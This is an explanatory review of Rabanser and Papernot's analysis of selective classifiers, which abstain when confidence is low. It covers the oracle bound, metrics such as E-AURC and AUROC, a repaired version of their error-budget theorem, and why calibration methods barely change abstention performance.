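# What it takes to build a good selective classifier: Rabanser and Papernot's analysis

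## What is a selective classifier, and how far is it from a perfect one?

A selective classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes but may decline to answer when its confidence is low. A hospital could have such a model label scans when its confidence is high and send the rest to a radiologist. The hospital would get fewer automatic answers but, ideally, fewer mistakes among them. The idea dates back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

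Ideally, a selective classifier would decline exactly the inputs it would get wrong. Real models also decline inputs they would have got right, and they give some wrong answers with high confidence. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) ask which parts of the learning setup bring the results of a finite model trained on finite data closer to those of a perfect ordering of inputs. They trace the shortfall to label noise, limited model capacity, bad ranking, finite samples, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and changes in the data. Stephan Rabanser did the work as a doctoral student of Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto, and has since moved to Princeton. The analysis first appeared as a chapter of his thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (August 2025), and then at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning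 conferences.

### Scores, thresholds and the oracle bound

A selective classifier pairs a classifier h, which gives each input a label, with a confidence score g, which gives each input a number. The model answers when the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. A neural network's final step usually turns its raw outputs into one probability per class. The most common confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

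Coverage, written c, is the fraction of inputs on which the model answers. Selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs. Gradually lowering the threshold raises coverage and traces a curve of selective accuracy against coverage. The curve ends at c = 1, where the model answers everything and selective accuracy equals the full-coverage accuracy, a. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged.

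For a fixed classifier, the oracle is an imaginary chooser who knows which answers are right and decides the order in which to accept them. If a fraction a of all the answers is right, the oracle accepts those first, so selective accuracy is 1 for every coverage c up to a. Beyond that, only wrong answers are left to accept. The accepted answers are then a fraction c of the total and the right ones still a fraction a, so selective accuracy is a/c. These values form the oracle bound, the highest selective accuracy possible at each coverage. The gap at a given coverage is the bound minus the model's selective accuracy.

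Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs. Ordered from most to least confident, its answers are R R R W R R R R W R, where R is right and W is wrong. Eight of the ten are right, so its accuracy is a = 0.8.

| Coverage | Right among accepted | Selective accuracy | Oracle bound | Gap | Gap with the first error moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0 |
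| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 7 of 9 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 8 of 10 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

At coverage 0.4 the model is less accurate than it would be with no abstention, because one of its four answers is a confident mistake. Moving that mistake to the end of the list removes the gap at coverage 0.5 without changing any prediction. At full coverage the gap is zero in any order, because the model answers everything.

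The gap measures how much selective accuracy a model loses through its choice of which inputs to accept, given its overall accuracy. A model with a small gap can therefore still be a poor classifier. For example, a model with a = 0.5 and a perfect ordering has no gap at any coverage, but its selective accuracy at coverage 0.8 is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, well below the 0.875 in the table.

The bound also assumes knowledge of which answers turned out to be correct. Rabanser and Papernot describe the oracle as ranking inputs by correctness probability, the true chance that the model's answer to a given input is right. That ranking reaches the bound only if each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so they assume there is no Bayes noise, meaning error that no classifier can avoid because the input does not determine the label. If every input had a correctness probability of 0.8, all scores would perform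 equally well on average, and each would leave an average gap of 0.2 from the bound at half coverage.

### What earlier theory left open

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) works out how well abstention can do when the labels contain no noise and the true rule is one of the candidate classifiers. Its strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the training data and answers only where they all agree. The true rule is among them, so an accepted answer is never wrong. With finitely many candidates, the share of inputs the strategy must decline shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many, this is not guaranteed in general. For linear classifiers, the paper constructs a case in which any learner with guaranteed zero error has to reject every input. Nearly everyone selects by thresholding a confidence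 score, which is not the best rule in this setting.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011) dropped the noise-free assumption and required only that, with high probability, the model do as well on the inputs it accepts as the best classifier in the candidate set. The strategy requires finding the candidate with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard, so the experiments used an approximation built from support vector machines, an older type of classifier. On the Pima medical dataset, the approximation's error fell to zero as it declined more inputs, while the usual score (distance from the decision boundary) never got the error below 8%.

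An engineer with a trained network cannot use either result to work out what to fix. Even the best classifier in the set may fall far short of the oracle bound, and the theory does not break that gap down by cause. Rabanser and Papernot set out to provide that breakdown.

### One number for the whole curve

Comparing models by their whole curves is awkward, particularly when the curves cross. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed a single number instead. They plotted selective risk (one minus selective accuracy) against coverage, took the area under the curve (AURC), and subtracted the area under the oracle's curve for the same classifier. The difference, called the excess AURC or E-AURC, equals the area of the gap over all coverages. Lower is better, and a perfect ordering scores zero.

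In Rabanser and Papernot's example, a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had a risk of about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 at half coverage. The oracle's risk would be zero up to coverage 0.71, and the area under its risk-coverage curve was 0.048. For the ten inputs above, averaging the gap over the ten coverage levels gives an E-AURC of 0.100. Moving the first error to the end reduces it to 0.0125.

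A score that ranks inputs at random is a useful baseline. Its selective accuracy is a at every coverage, on average. Up to c = a the gap is 1 − a, which contributes an area of a(1 − a). From c = a to c = 1 the gap is a/c − a, which integrates to −a ln a − a(1 − a). The total area is −a ln a.

The area is 0.179 at a = 0.8, 0.095 at 0.9 and 0.049 at 0.95. It shrinks as accuracy rises even though the score is pure noise in every case. (The formula peaks at an accuracy of about 0.37, and below that the trend reverses.) Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, made the same point with two models that give every input the same confidence, which therefore can't separate right answers from wrong ones. They calculated an E-AURC of 0.178 for the model with 80% accuracy and 0.318 for the one with 20%.

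Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed to fix this by dividing E-AURC by its value for a random ranking. A perfect order then scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the accuracy. Random orders of the ten inputs have an average E-AURC of 0.169 (slightly below the formula's value because there are only ten inputs), so the original list's normalized score is about 0.59.

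### Which metric?

Researchers still disagree about which summary metric to use, partly because they designed their metrics for different purposes. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, needed to compare models trained under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example but lowers its accuracy. The standard way to compare models of different accuracy is to stop training the better ones early, so that all the accuracies match. But each step of private training uses up some of the privacy allowance, so a model stopped early is more private than intended, and the comparison no longer reflects the intended privacy levels. Rabanser and colleagues instead measured the area between each model's curve and the oracle bound for its accuracy. They called this the accuracy-normalised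 score, and it is the same area as E-AURC.

On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the score for MSP rose from 0.019 without privacy to 0.105 at the loosest privacy setting and 0.205 at the strictest. They interpret the rise as damage to selective prediction beyond the lost accuracy. Some of it probably is, and their synthetic example, in which stricter privacy makes a model more confident in a wrong answer, shows how this could happen. But the score also rises when accuracy falls and ranking ability is unchanged, so it mixes the two effects, and "normalised" is too strong a word for it.

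Galil and colleagues compared 523 image classifiers of widely differing accuracy and wanted a measure of ranking alone. They favoured AUROC, which in this setting is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random order gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any accuracy. In one of their examples, two models pick stocks. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports the same confidence. The second is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so an investor who acts only on the 0.6s never loses. The first model still has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.05. The second model's AURC is 0.12 by their calculation, or 0.23 by the closed formula for a perfect ordering. AUROC favours the second model, with 1 against 0.5, and so does E-AURC, with 0 against 0.049. They found a similar conflict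 between real networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than a vision transformer called ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not exceed 95% selective accuracy at any coverage, while the transformer did so at every coverage below one half.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't measure how often the classifier is right. AUROC and AURC can also rank the same two scores differently. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes AUGRC, a single metric meant to improve whenever either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. Like AURC, it averages over coverages, but it counts wrong accepted answers as a share of all inputs rather than of accepted inputs only.

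The change of denominator matters most at the top of the list. Suppose two lists of ten inputs each contain two errors, in first and last place in one list and in fifth and sixth place in the other. Both lists have an accuracy of 0.8, an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of 0.11, but E-AURC is 0.272 for the first and 0.118 for the second. In any list of ten, moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. Either move lowers AUGRC by 0.01.

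Traub and colleagues regard this top-heaviness as a defect. On CIFAR-10, AURC was better for one scoring method than for another that had both higher accuracy and higher AUROC. The difference came from a handful of very confident mistakes, out of 446 in all, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. But calling top-heaviness a defect means assuming that AUROC is the right standard for ranking. Someone who plans to accept only the most confident third of answers has good reason to prefer the list with its errors in fifth and sixth place. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps E-AURC for roughly this reason, because it focuses on low coverage, and uses it alongside a measure of full-coverage performance. In that study the two metrics ranked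 methods in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

These numbers are computed only from which answers are right and wrong, so none of them reflects how serious a mistake is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and hence the same AURC and E-AURC, while one makes much more serious errors. Rabanser and Papernot list errors of unequal severity among the limits of their analysis. Many researchers now report several measures together. For example, *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image-classification study, gives AUROC, AURC and the risk at four fixed coverages. Where an application requires a certain accuracy, Galil and colleagues recommend reporting the coverage that the model can reach at that accuracy, which seems hard to improve on.

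Rabanser and Papernot chose E-AURC and printed the curves beside it. This works well for comparing two scores on the same classifier, because the accuracy is the same and the oracle's area cancels out. But their experiments also compare different classifiers, from a small network to a large one, and E-AURC can then improve just because accuracy is higher. For a random score, raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers E-AURC from 0.306 to 0.179, even though the score is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

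## Where does the gap come from?

E-AURC measures the size of the gap but not its causes. Rabanser and Papernot address the causes with an inequality, their Theorem 1, which caps the gap at each coverage by a sum of error terms. They call the result an error budget, which is meant to let an engineer find the largest term and work on it first. The inequality is false as printed. A small change to one term makes it true, but the terms still add up to more than the gap because some mistakes count twice. Splitting the gap slightly differently gives terms that add up to it exactly, and in this version a weak model is a much less direct cause of the gap than the theorem suggests.

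### The terms of the theorem

The theorem covers problems with two labels, 0 and 1. η(x) is the probability that input x has label 1. The best possible classifier answers 1 when η(x) is above one half and 0 when it is below, so it is right with probability max(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The correctness probability η_h(x) is the probability that the actual classifier h is right about x. It equals η(x) if h answers 1 and 1 − η(x) if h answers 0.

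At coverage c, let A be the set of inputs the model accepts, and let R be the set a perfect ranker would accept. A perfect ranker is someone who knows η_h for every input and accepts the inputs with the highest values first. The oracle also knows how each uncertain case turned out. E[... | A] is the average over the inputs in A.

Bayes noise is E[1 − max(η, 1 − η) | A], the error rate that the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.

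Approximation error should be the extra error on those inputs that occurs because h is less accurate than the best classifier. Rabanser and Papernot write it as E[|η_h − η| | A], the average absolute difference between the chance that h is right and the chance that the label is 1.

Ranking error is E[η_h | R] − E[η_h | A], the selective accuracy the model loses by accepting A instead of R. It cannot be negative because R contains the inputs with the highest correctness probabilities.

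Theorem 1 then reads:

gap(c) ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error

The bound includes a statistical term because we can only estimate the true gap from n test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated gap is at most the same sum plus C√(log(1/δ)/n), where C is a constant that Rabanser and Papernot leave unspecified. This term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. It covers only the error from using a finite test set. A shortage of training data counts as approximation error because it makes h worse. The statistical term is also the same at every coverage, which is too optimistic when coverage is low. At coverage c, selective accuracy is an average over only about cn answers, so its sampling error shrinks as 1/√(cn), not 1/√n.

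Outside the theorem, Rabanser and Papernot add a remainder for practical imperfections, mainly optimization error and distribution shift. They define optimization error as the difference between the training loss the network reached and the lowest it could have reached. They bound distribution shift from above with the integral probability metric, which is the largest difference, across a class of functions, between a function's average on the training data and its average on the new data. Two smaller parts cover tied scores and the error in setting the threshold. A threshold chosen on m validation inputs typically misses the intended coverage c by something like √(c(1 − c)/m).

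The optimization term looks redundant. Theorem 1 is about a given classifier, so the approximation error of a badly trained network is already larger. Optimization error is also in units of training loss, and must be converted before it can be added to a difference in accuracy. The shift term makes more sense, but only if the other terms are measured on data resembling the training set. If noise, approximation and ranking are measured on the new data, they already include the effects of the shift.

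### A counterexample and a repair

Suppose every input has a 0.3 chance of label 1, and the model always answers 1. Its accuracy is 0.3. At any coverage up to 0.3, the oracle bound is 1 and selective accuracy is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7.

The best classifier would always answer 0 and be wrong 30% of the time, so Bayes noise is 0.3. All inputs are alike, so ranking error is 0. Because the model answers 1, η_h equals η, and the approximation error, as printed, is also 0. These terms sum to 0.3, which is less than half the gap they should bound.

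The same problem arises in ordinary cases. Whenever a model answers 1, η_h equals η by definition, so the printed term is zero no matter how bad the answer is. When a model answers 0, the term becomes |1 − 2η|, which reaches its maximum of 1 when η = 0 and the answer is certainly right. A flawless classifier on noise-free data with equal numbers of 0s and 1s would have a printed approximation error of 0.5 at full coverage. Swapping the names of the two labels can also change the term, even though the classifier is the same.

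Replacing |η_h − η| with max(η, 1 − η) − η_h fixes the term. The new expression is zero when h picks the more likely label, and otherwise equals the accuracy h loses by picking the other one. It also matches Rabanser and Papernot's verbal description of the term as the distance from the best classifier on the selected inputs. In the counterexample it equals 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the sum becomes 0.7, which equals the gap. The fix also works for any number of classes if the probability of the most likely class replaces max(η, 1 − η).

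Proving the repaired inequality takes a few lines. For each accepted input, noise plus approximation error is

[1 − max(η, 1 − η)] + [max(η, 1 − η) − η_h] = 1 − η_h

The average of 1 − η_h over A is the model's error rate on the inputs it accepts, which equals one minus selective accuracy. The gap is the oracle bound minus selective accuracy, and the bound is never above 1, so the gap cannot exceed that error rate. This inequality holds without ranking error, and adding ranking error keeps the inequality true because ranking error is never negative.

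The original proof has a few errors. The short version sets the gap equal to the sum of ranking error, Bayes noise, and a third term, which is η_h minus a correctness indicator (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over A. This third term is always zero, because η_h is by definition the probability of a right answer, so it can't represent approximation error.

The longer version, in an appendix, starts with a correct step:

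gap(c) = (oracle bound − E[η_h | R]) + ranking error

Rabanser and Papernot then assert that noise and approximation error bound the bracketed term. Their argument requires the distance between η and the indicator to be at most 1 − max(η, 1 − η). This fails for a wrong answer with η = 0.9, where the distance is 0.9 and the limit is 0.1.

The appendix also argues that a classifier with accuracy a must have a correctness probability of 1 on at least a fraction a of inputs. This is wrong, because a classifier with a correctness probability of 0.8 on every input has accuracy 0.8 but no input with a probability of 1. The oracle bound still holds, since an earlier chapter of Rabanser's thesis derives it by counting correct answers, without using probabilities.

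The thesis has the same approximation term and the same short proof as the conference article, and the article's NeurIPS page lists no correction. Readers can check the counterexample using only the definitions and some arithmetic.

### Double counting

A slightly richer example shows how the repaired terms relate to the gap. Suppose the inputs fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of inputs | Model's correctness probability | Best classifier's |
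|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Misjudged | 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All the error on the ambiguous inputs is label noise. The model picks the less likely label on the misjudged inputs. Its full-coverage accuracy is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.8. The confidence score is highest for the clear inputs, but it wrongly ranks the misjudged inputs above the ambiguous ones.

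At coverage 0.7, the model accepts the clear and misjudged groups. Its selective accuracy is (0.5 + 0.06)/0.7 = 0.8, no better than without abstention. The oracle bound is 1, so the gap is 0.2. A perfect ranker would accept the clear inputs and two thirds of the ambiguous ones, for a selective accuracy of (0.5 + 0.16)/0.7 = 0.943. Ranking error therefore contributes 0.143 to the gap. The remaining 0.057 comes from noise in the ambiguous inputs that even a perfect ranker has to accept to reach this coverage.

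The theorem measures noise and approximation error on the inputs the model actually accepted. Here the misjudged group contributes 0.2 × 0.3/0.7 = 0.086 of noise and 0.2 × 0.4/0.7 = 0.114 of approximation error. Those two already make up the whole gap of 0.2. Adding the ranking error brings the total to 0.343. (With the approximation term as printed, the total would be 0.229 if the model answered 1 on every accepted input and 1.057 if it answered 0, and no gap in accuracy can be larger than 1.)

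The extra 0.143 comes from double counting. Accepting the misjudged inputs lowers selective accuracy. In the theorem, this loss appears once as noise and approximation error, because the answers on those inputs are often wrong, and much of it appears again as ranking error, because the model should have accepted other inputs. At any coverage up to a, noise and the repaired approximation error add up to exactly the gap, so the full sum is too large by the ranking error.

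None of this makes the repaired theorem wrong, because an inequality can be loose. But a budget is useful only if its items add up to the total. An engineer who took the theorem's figures at face value would see 0.114 of approximation error at coverage 0.7, although a better score alone would reduce the gap to 0.057 with the same classifier.

### A split that adds up

The fix is to measure noise and approximation error on R, the perfect ranker's set, and leave ranking error unchanged. The three terms then add up to the gap exactly for coverage up to a. This follows from the first step of the appendix proof, which is correct. At these coverages the oracle bound is 1, and 1 − E[η_h | R] is the error rate on R, which splits into noise and approximation error as before.

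Above coverage a, the oracle bound of a/c already allows for a fraction 1 − a/c of wrong answers, which has to be subtracted. The figures for the three groups follow. Noise and approximation error are measured on R in every column except the last.

| Coverage | Gap | Ranking error | Noise | Approximation error | Allowance | Theorem's sum, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
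| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0 | 0 | 0.343 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.089 | 0.056 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At full coverage every model has a gap of zero, but the theorem's sum is 0.2, which is simply the model's error rate.

Approximation error stays at zero up to coverage 0.8. With two labels, h is correct with probability below one half on any input where it picks the less likely label, so a perfect ranker adds these inputs to R last.

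In the extreme case of noise-free labels, every correctness probability is 0 or 1, so a perfect ranker does as well as the oracle and the whole gap is ranking error at every coverage. Approximation error contributes nothing directly, however weak the model is, because the oracle bound is already based on the model's accuracy. The repaired theorem would instead count each accepted mistake twice, and up to coverage a its sum would be exactly double the gap.

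This changes how to read Rabanser and Papernot's statement that approximation error is a key driver of the gap. A more capable network may well have a smaller gap, but with clean labels the reduction can only come from lower ranking error. Either the network's scores separate right answers from wrong ones better, or it makes fewer mistakes that a poor score could misrank.

Noise, which Rabanser and Papernot call the one irreducible term, can't be reduced for a fixed set of accepted inputs, but a model that abstains can reduce it by choosing which inputs to accept. In the example, the model accepts no noise at coverage 0.5. At coverage 0.7 it accepts 0.086, while a perfect ranker would accept 0.057.

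They also offer a second measure of ranking quality, the share of all inputs that are in exactly one of A and R. At coverage 0.7 this is 0.4, because the model accepted the misjudged 20% of inputs in place of an equal number of ambiguous ones. Rabanser and Papernot state that ranking error can never exceed this share, but this is only guaranteed when coverage is at least one half. For example, if a model accepts a tenth of the inputs and gets them all wrong, when it would certainly have got another tenth right, the ranking error is 1 and the share is 0.2. The correct limit is the share divided by 2c, which is 1 in this example.

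### Why the terms do not stay separate

Even an exact split of the gap describes one classifier as it stands and does not predict what a given improvement would achieve. Rabanser and Papernot warn that their terms interact. If the confidence score is MSP, a network that estimates η more accurately has a lower approximation error, and its scores also tend to follow η_h more closely, which lowers ranking error. A separate component that re-scores the inputs can reduce ranking error without changing h. They list as a limitation that extra capacity often improves both approximation and ranking, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to one cause. Some training methods also change both the ranking and the full-coverage accuracy.

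The interaction extends beyond their MSP example, because ranking error can fall even when the scores don't change. Suppose an engineer retrains the three-group model to pick the more likely label on the misjudged inputs, which raises their probability of being correct from 0.3 to 0.7, without changing any confidence scores. At coverage 0.7, selective accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.914. Ranking error drops from 0.143 to 0.029, because accepting the misjudged inputs in place of better ones now lowers accuracy much less.

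If the engineer corrects the order of the scores instead and keeps the old classifier, selective accuracy at that coverage rises to 0.943. Doing both also gives 0.943. At this coverage, the better classifier therefore adds 0.114 to selective accuracy if it is the first change, and nothing if the scores are already in the right order. At full coverage, it raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.88, which no change to the scores could do.

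The split between noise and ranking error is also hard to measure, because it depends on η_h, and an ordinary test set, with one label per input, records only whether each answer was right. Suppose one model has a correctness probability of 0.8 on every input, and another is certain to be right on 80% of inputs and certain to be wrong on the rest. If each model gives every input the same confidence, the two have the same expected curve. Yet the gap is all noise for the first model and all ranking error for the second, where a good enough score would remove it.

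Rabanser and Papernot conclude that each component can be measured separately, but their main experiments vary one factor at a time and record only the total gap. Telling the two models apart requires more information. One option is to collect several labels for each input, which they recommend for estimating noise. Another is to look for a feature of the inputs that predicts which answers will be wrong. If such a feature exists, at least part of the gap is ranking error. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed it.

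## Does better calibration help a model know when to abstain?

Ranking error is the part of the gap that a better confidence score could remove. Engineers often calibrate an overconfident network by adjusting its scores until they match how often it is right. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the usual methods barely affect abstention because they change the scores but not their order. This is mostly right, but temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception, and calibrating separately within subgroups of inputs can help a good deal.

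### What calibration measures

A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value t, a fraction t of the answers with score t are right. Researchers usually measure how far a model falls short of this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence and take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

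Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 60 of them and gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. It assigns 0.70 to the other 40 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The two stock-picking models that Galil and colleagues described are an extreme case. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and has an ECE of 0, while the other ranks every right answer above every wrong one and has an ECE of 0.4.

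In real networks, too, calibration can improve while ranking gets worse, and vice versa. Galil and colleagues tested their 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Larger models had worse ECE but better AUROC in a family of networks called DLA, and better ECE but worse AUROC in another called XCiT.

### Why rescaling leaves the order alone

Many calibration methods pass a trained model's score through a function φ fitted on held-out data. If φ is strictly increasing, it keeps the scores in the same order, and an input passes the old threshold τ exactly when its new score passes φ(τ). The model therefore accepts the same inputs as before at any given coverage, and its selective accuracy, gap and E-AURC don't change. In the example above, mapping 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.70 to 0.65 reduces the ECE to zero, but the model still accepts the same 60 answers first.

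Calibration does matter to someone who sets a threshold by reading confidence as the probability that an answer is correct. A hospital that accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 would accept 60 answers from the uncalibrated model, and only 85% of them would be correct. After calibration it would accept none, because the model isn't 90% accurate on either group. But this only moves the hospital to a different point on the same curve. If it sets the threshold by measuring accuracy or coverage on held-out data, it doesn't need calibrated scores.

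Rabanser and Papernot add that monotone calibration, which rescales confidence scores without changing their order, reduces approximation error. Under their own definitions it can't, because approximation error depends on the classifier's answers, the true label probabilities and the set of accepted inputs, and this rescaling changes none of them.

Histogram binning and isotonic regression preserve order only loosely. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy, and isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases but usually has flat stretches. Both create ties, and the model then chooses among tied inputs at random. Take the ten answers from the first section, R R R W R R R R W R, and suppose a bin gives the first five the same score. At coverage 0.3, expected selective accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.8. E-AURC rises from 0.100 to 0.155, although the bin's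 new score of 0.8 matches its accuracy exactly. (At coverage 0.4 the tie helps, because the original order had put a wrong answer fourth.) Rabanser and Papernot first list histogram binning among the methods that leave the gap unchanged, but they later warn against it because of these ties, and the warning is the more reliable of the two statements.

Changing the order doesn't guarantee improvement either. Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling adjust each class's raw scores separately, so they can reorder inputs. In his thesis, Rabanser recommended both methods and a form of binning to reduce the gap. The conference paper advises against them, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently lowered AUROC.

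### Temperature scaling is a partial exception

A network's logits are its raw outputs, one per class. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the network turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which reduces overconfidence. The predicted class never changes, because the largest logit stays the largest.

The order of the confidences across inputs can change, however. Call the top logit minus another class's logit a margin. The model's confidence is then

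1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−margin/T) over the other classes)

With two classes, each input has only one margin, so the input with the larger margin has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more classes, the temperature affects how much each margin contributes to an input's confidence.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. One input has logits (−2, −3, −3), so its margins are both 1. The other has logits (0, −0.1, −3), so its margins are 0.1 and 3.

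| Temperature | Confidence on the first input | Confidence on the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| 1.72 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

The closest rival class dominates the sum at low temperatures, and the second input has a very close one. At high temperatures, the ranking depends on the total of the margins, which is 3.1 for the second input and 2 for the first.

They argue that such swaps are rare. The two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures, they reason, so scaling can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs whose logits happen to match at the chosen T. This reasoning is mistaken because a pair can stay swapped after its confidences cross. The two inputs in the example have equal confidence only at T ≈ 1.72, but they stay swapped at every higher temperature. Scaling from T = 1 to T = 3 reverses every pair whose confidences cross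 once between those values. There could be many such pairs, but the number depends on the data and has to be measured.

Galil and colleagues measured this by comparing ImageNet models with and without temperature scaling. Scaling usually improved AUROC and selective performance, and they describe the benefit as large. Accuracy can't explain the gain, since scaling doesn't change any predictions. Oddly, scaling sometimes worsened ECE, which it is meant to improve.

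The general claim is softer in the conference paper than in the earlier thesis, which makes it easier to defend. In the thesis, Rabanser grouped temperature scaling with the methods that preserve order and leave the gap intact, while allowing that swaps could happen in theory. In the conference abstract, Rabanser and Papernot claim only that monotone calibration has "limited impact", and in the body of the paper they acknowledge the gains that Galil and colleagues found.

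### Four ways of scoring, compared

Rabanser and Papernot tested four approaches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes. They used a small network with two convolutional layers, the standard mid-sized ResNet-18, and the larger WideResNet-50. Two of the approaches, plain MSP and MSP after temperature scaling, use the same trained network.

The third, self-adaptive training, uses the given labels for the first half of training, then gradually replaces the labels of uncertain examples with the network's own predictions. It also gives the network an extra class for abstaining.

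The fourth is a deep ensemble of five networks that start from different random weights. Averaging their probabilities can reorder inputs in ways that rescaling one network's score can't. Suppose there are two classes, and the first network has a confidence of 0.9 on each of two inputs. On one input, all five networks give the same class a probability of 0.9, so the average is 0.9. On the other, three networks give a class 0.9 and two give it 0.1, so the average is 0.58. The ensemble accepts the first input well before the second, while the first network alone scores them equally.

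Each cell in the table gives E-AURC and then ECE, averaged over five random seeds. Lower is better for both.

| Approach | Small network, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Small network, StanfordCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 | 0.176 / 0.110 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 | 0.177 / 0.025 |
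| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 | 0.166 / 0.058 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 | 0.159 / 0.025 |

The first column of figures is the best evidence for their view of temperature scaling. Scaling removed about 94% of the small network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 but lowered E-AURC by only 0.001. The ResNet-18 column is weaker evidence, because scaling hardly changed the ECE there either. On StanfordCars, the scaled network and the ensemble have the same ECE, 0.025, but the ensemble's E-AURC is 0.018 lower. Self-adaptive training left the small network's ECE on CIFAR-100 at 0.116, far worse than scaling did, but gave a lower E-AURC.

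On CIFAR-10 there was much less to gain. The temperature-scaled WideResNet-50 had an E-AURC of just 0.003.

These results don't fit well with those of Galil and colleagues. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, so margins can differ in pattern in more ways. Galil and colleagues also took their models from public repositories, where training methods vary widely. Either factor could explain the difference, but neither study tests this.

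Rabanser and Papernot conclude that only methods able to re-rank inputs can meaningfully improve selective performance. For a fixed classifier this is true by definition, since E-AURC depends only on how the inputs are ranked. But self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the classifier. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any of its members, and at these accuracies that alone tends to lower E-AURC. If averaging raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.80, E-AURC for a random ranking would fall from 0.201 to 0.179, or by 11%. The ensemble of ResNet-18s cut E-AURC by 21%, so on that assumption accuracy alone could account for about half of the improvement. The tables list no accuracies, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from ranking.

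*Towards Better Selective Classification* raises the same doubt about training methods that add a separate selection component or an extra output for abstaining. Its experiments suggest that these methods do well because they train a classifier that generalizes better, and that selecting by the classifier's own class scores works better than using the added part. Self-adaptive training, which adds an abstain class, is one of these methods. Its gains in the table are also small, between 0.003 and 0.010, and the tables don't report the spread across the five seeds.

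A cleaner experiment would keep one network's answers and use the ensemble only to score them. Accuracy would then be the same in both arms, so any change in E-AURC would come from a change in ranking. Methods that replace the score after training make such comparisons easy, and *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* searches for the best of these methods.

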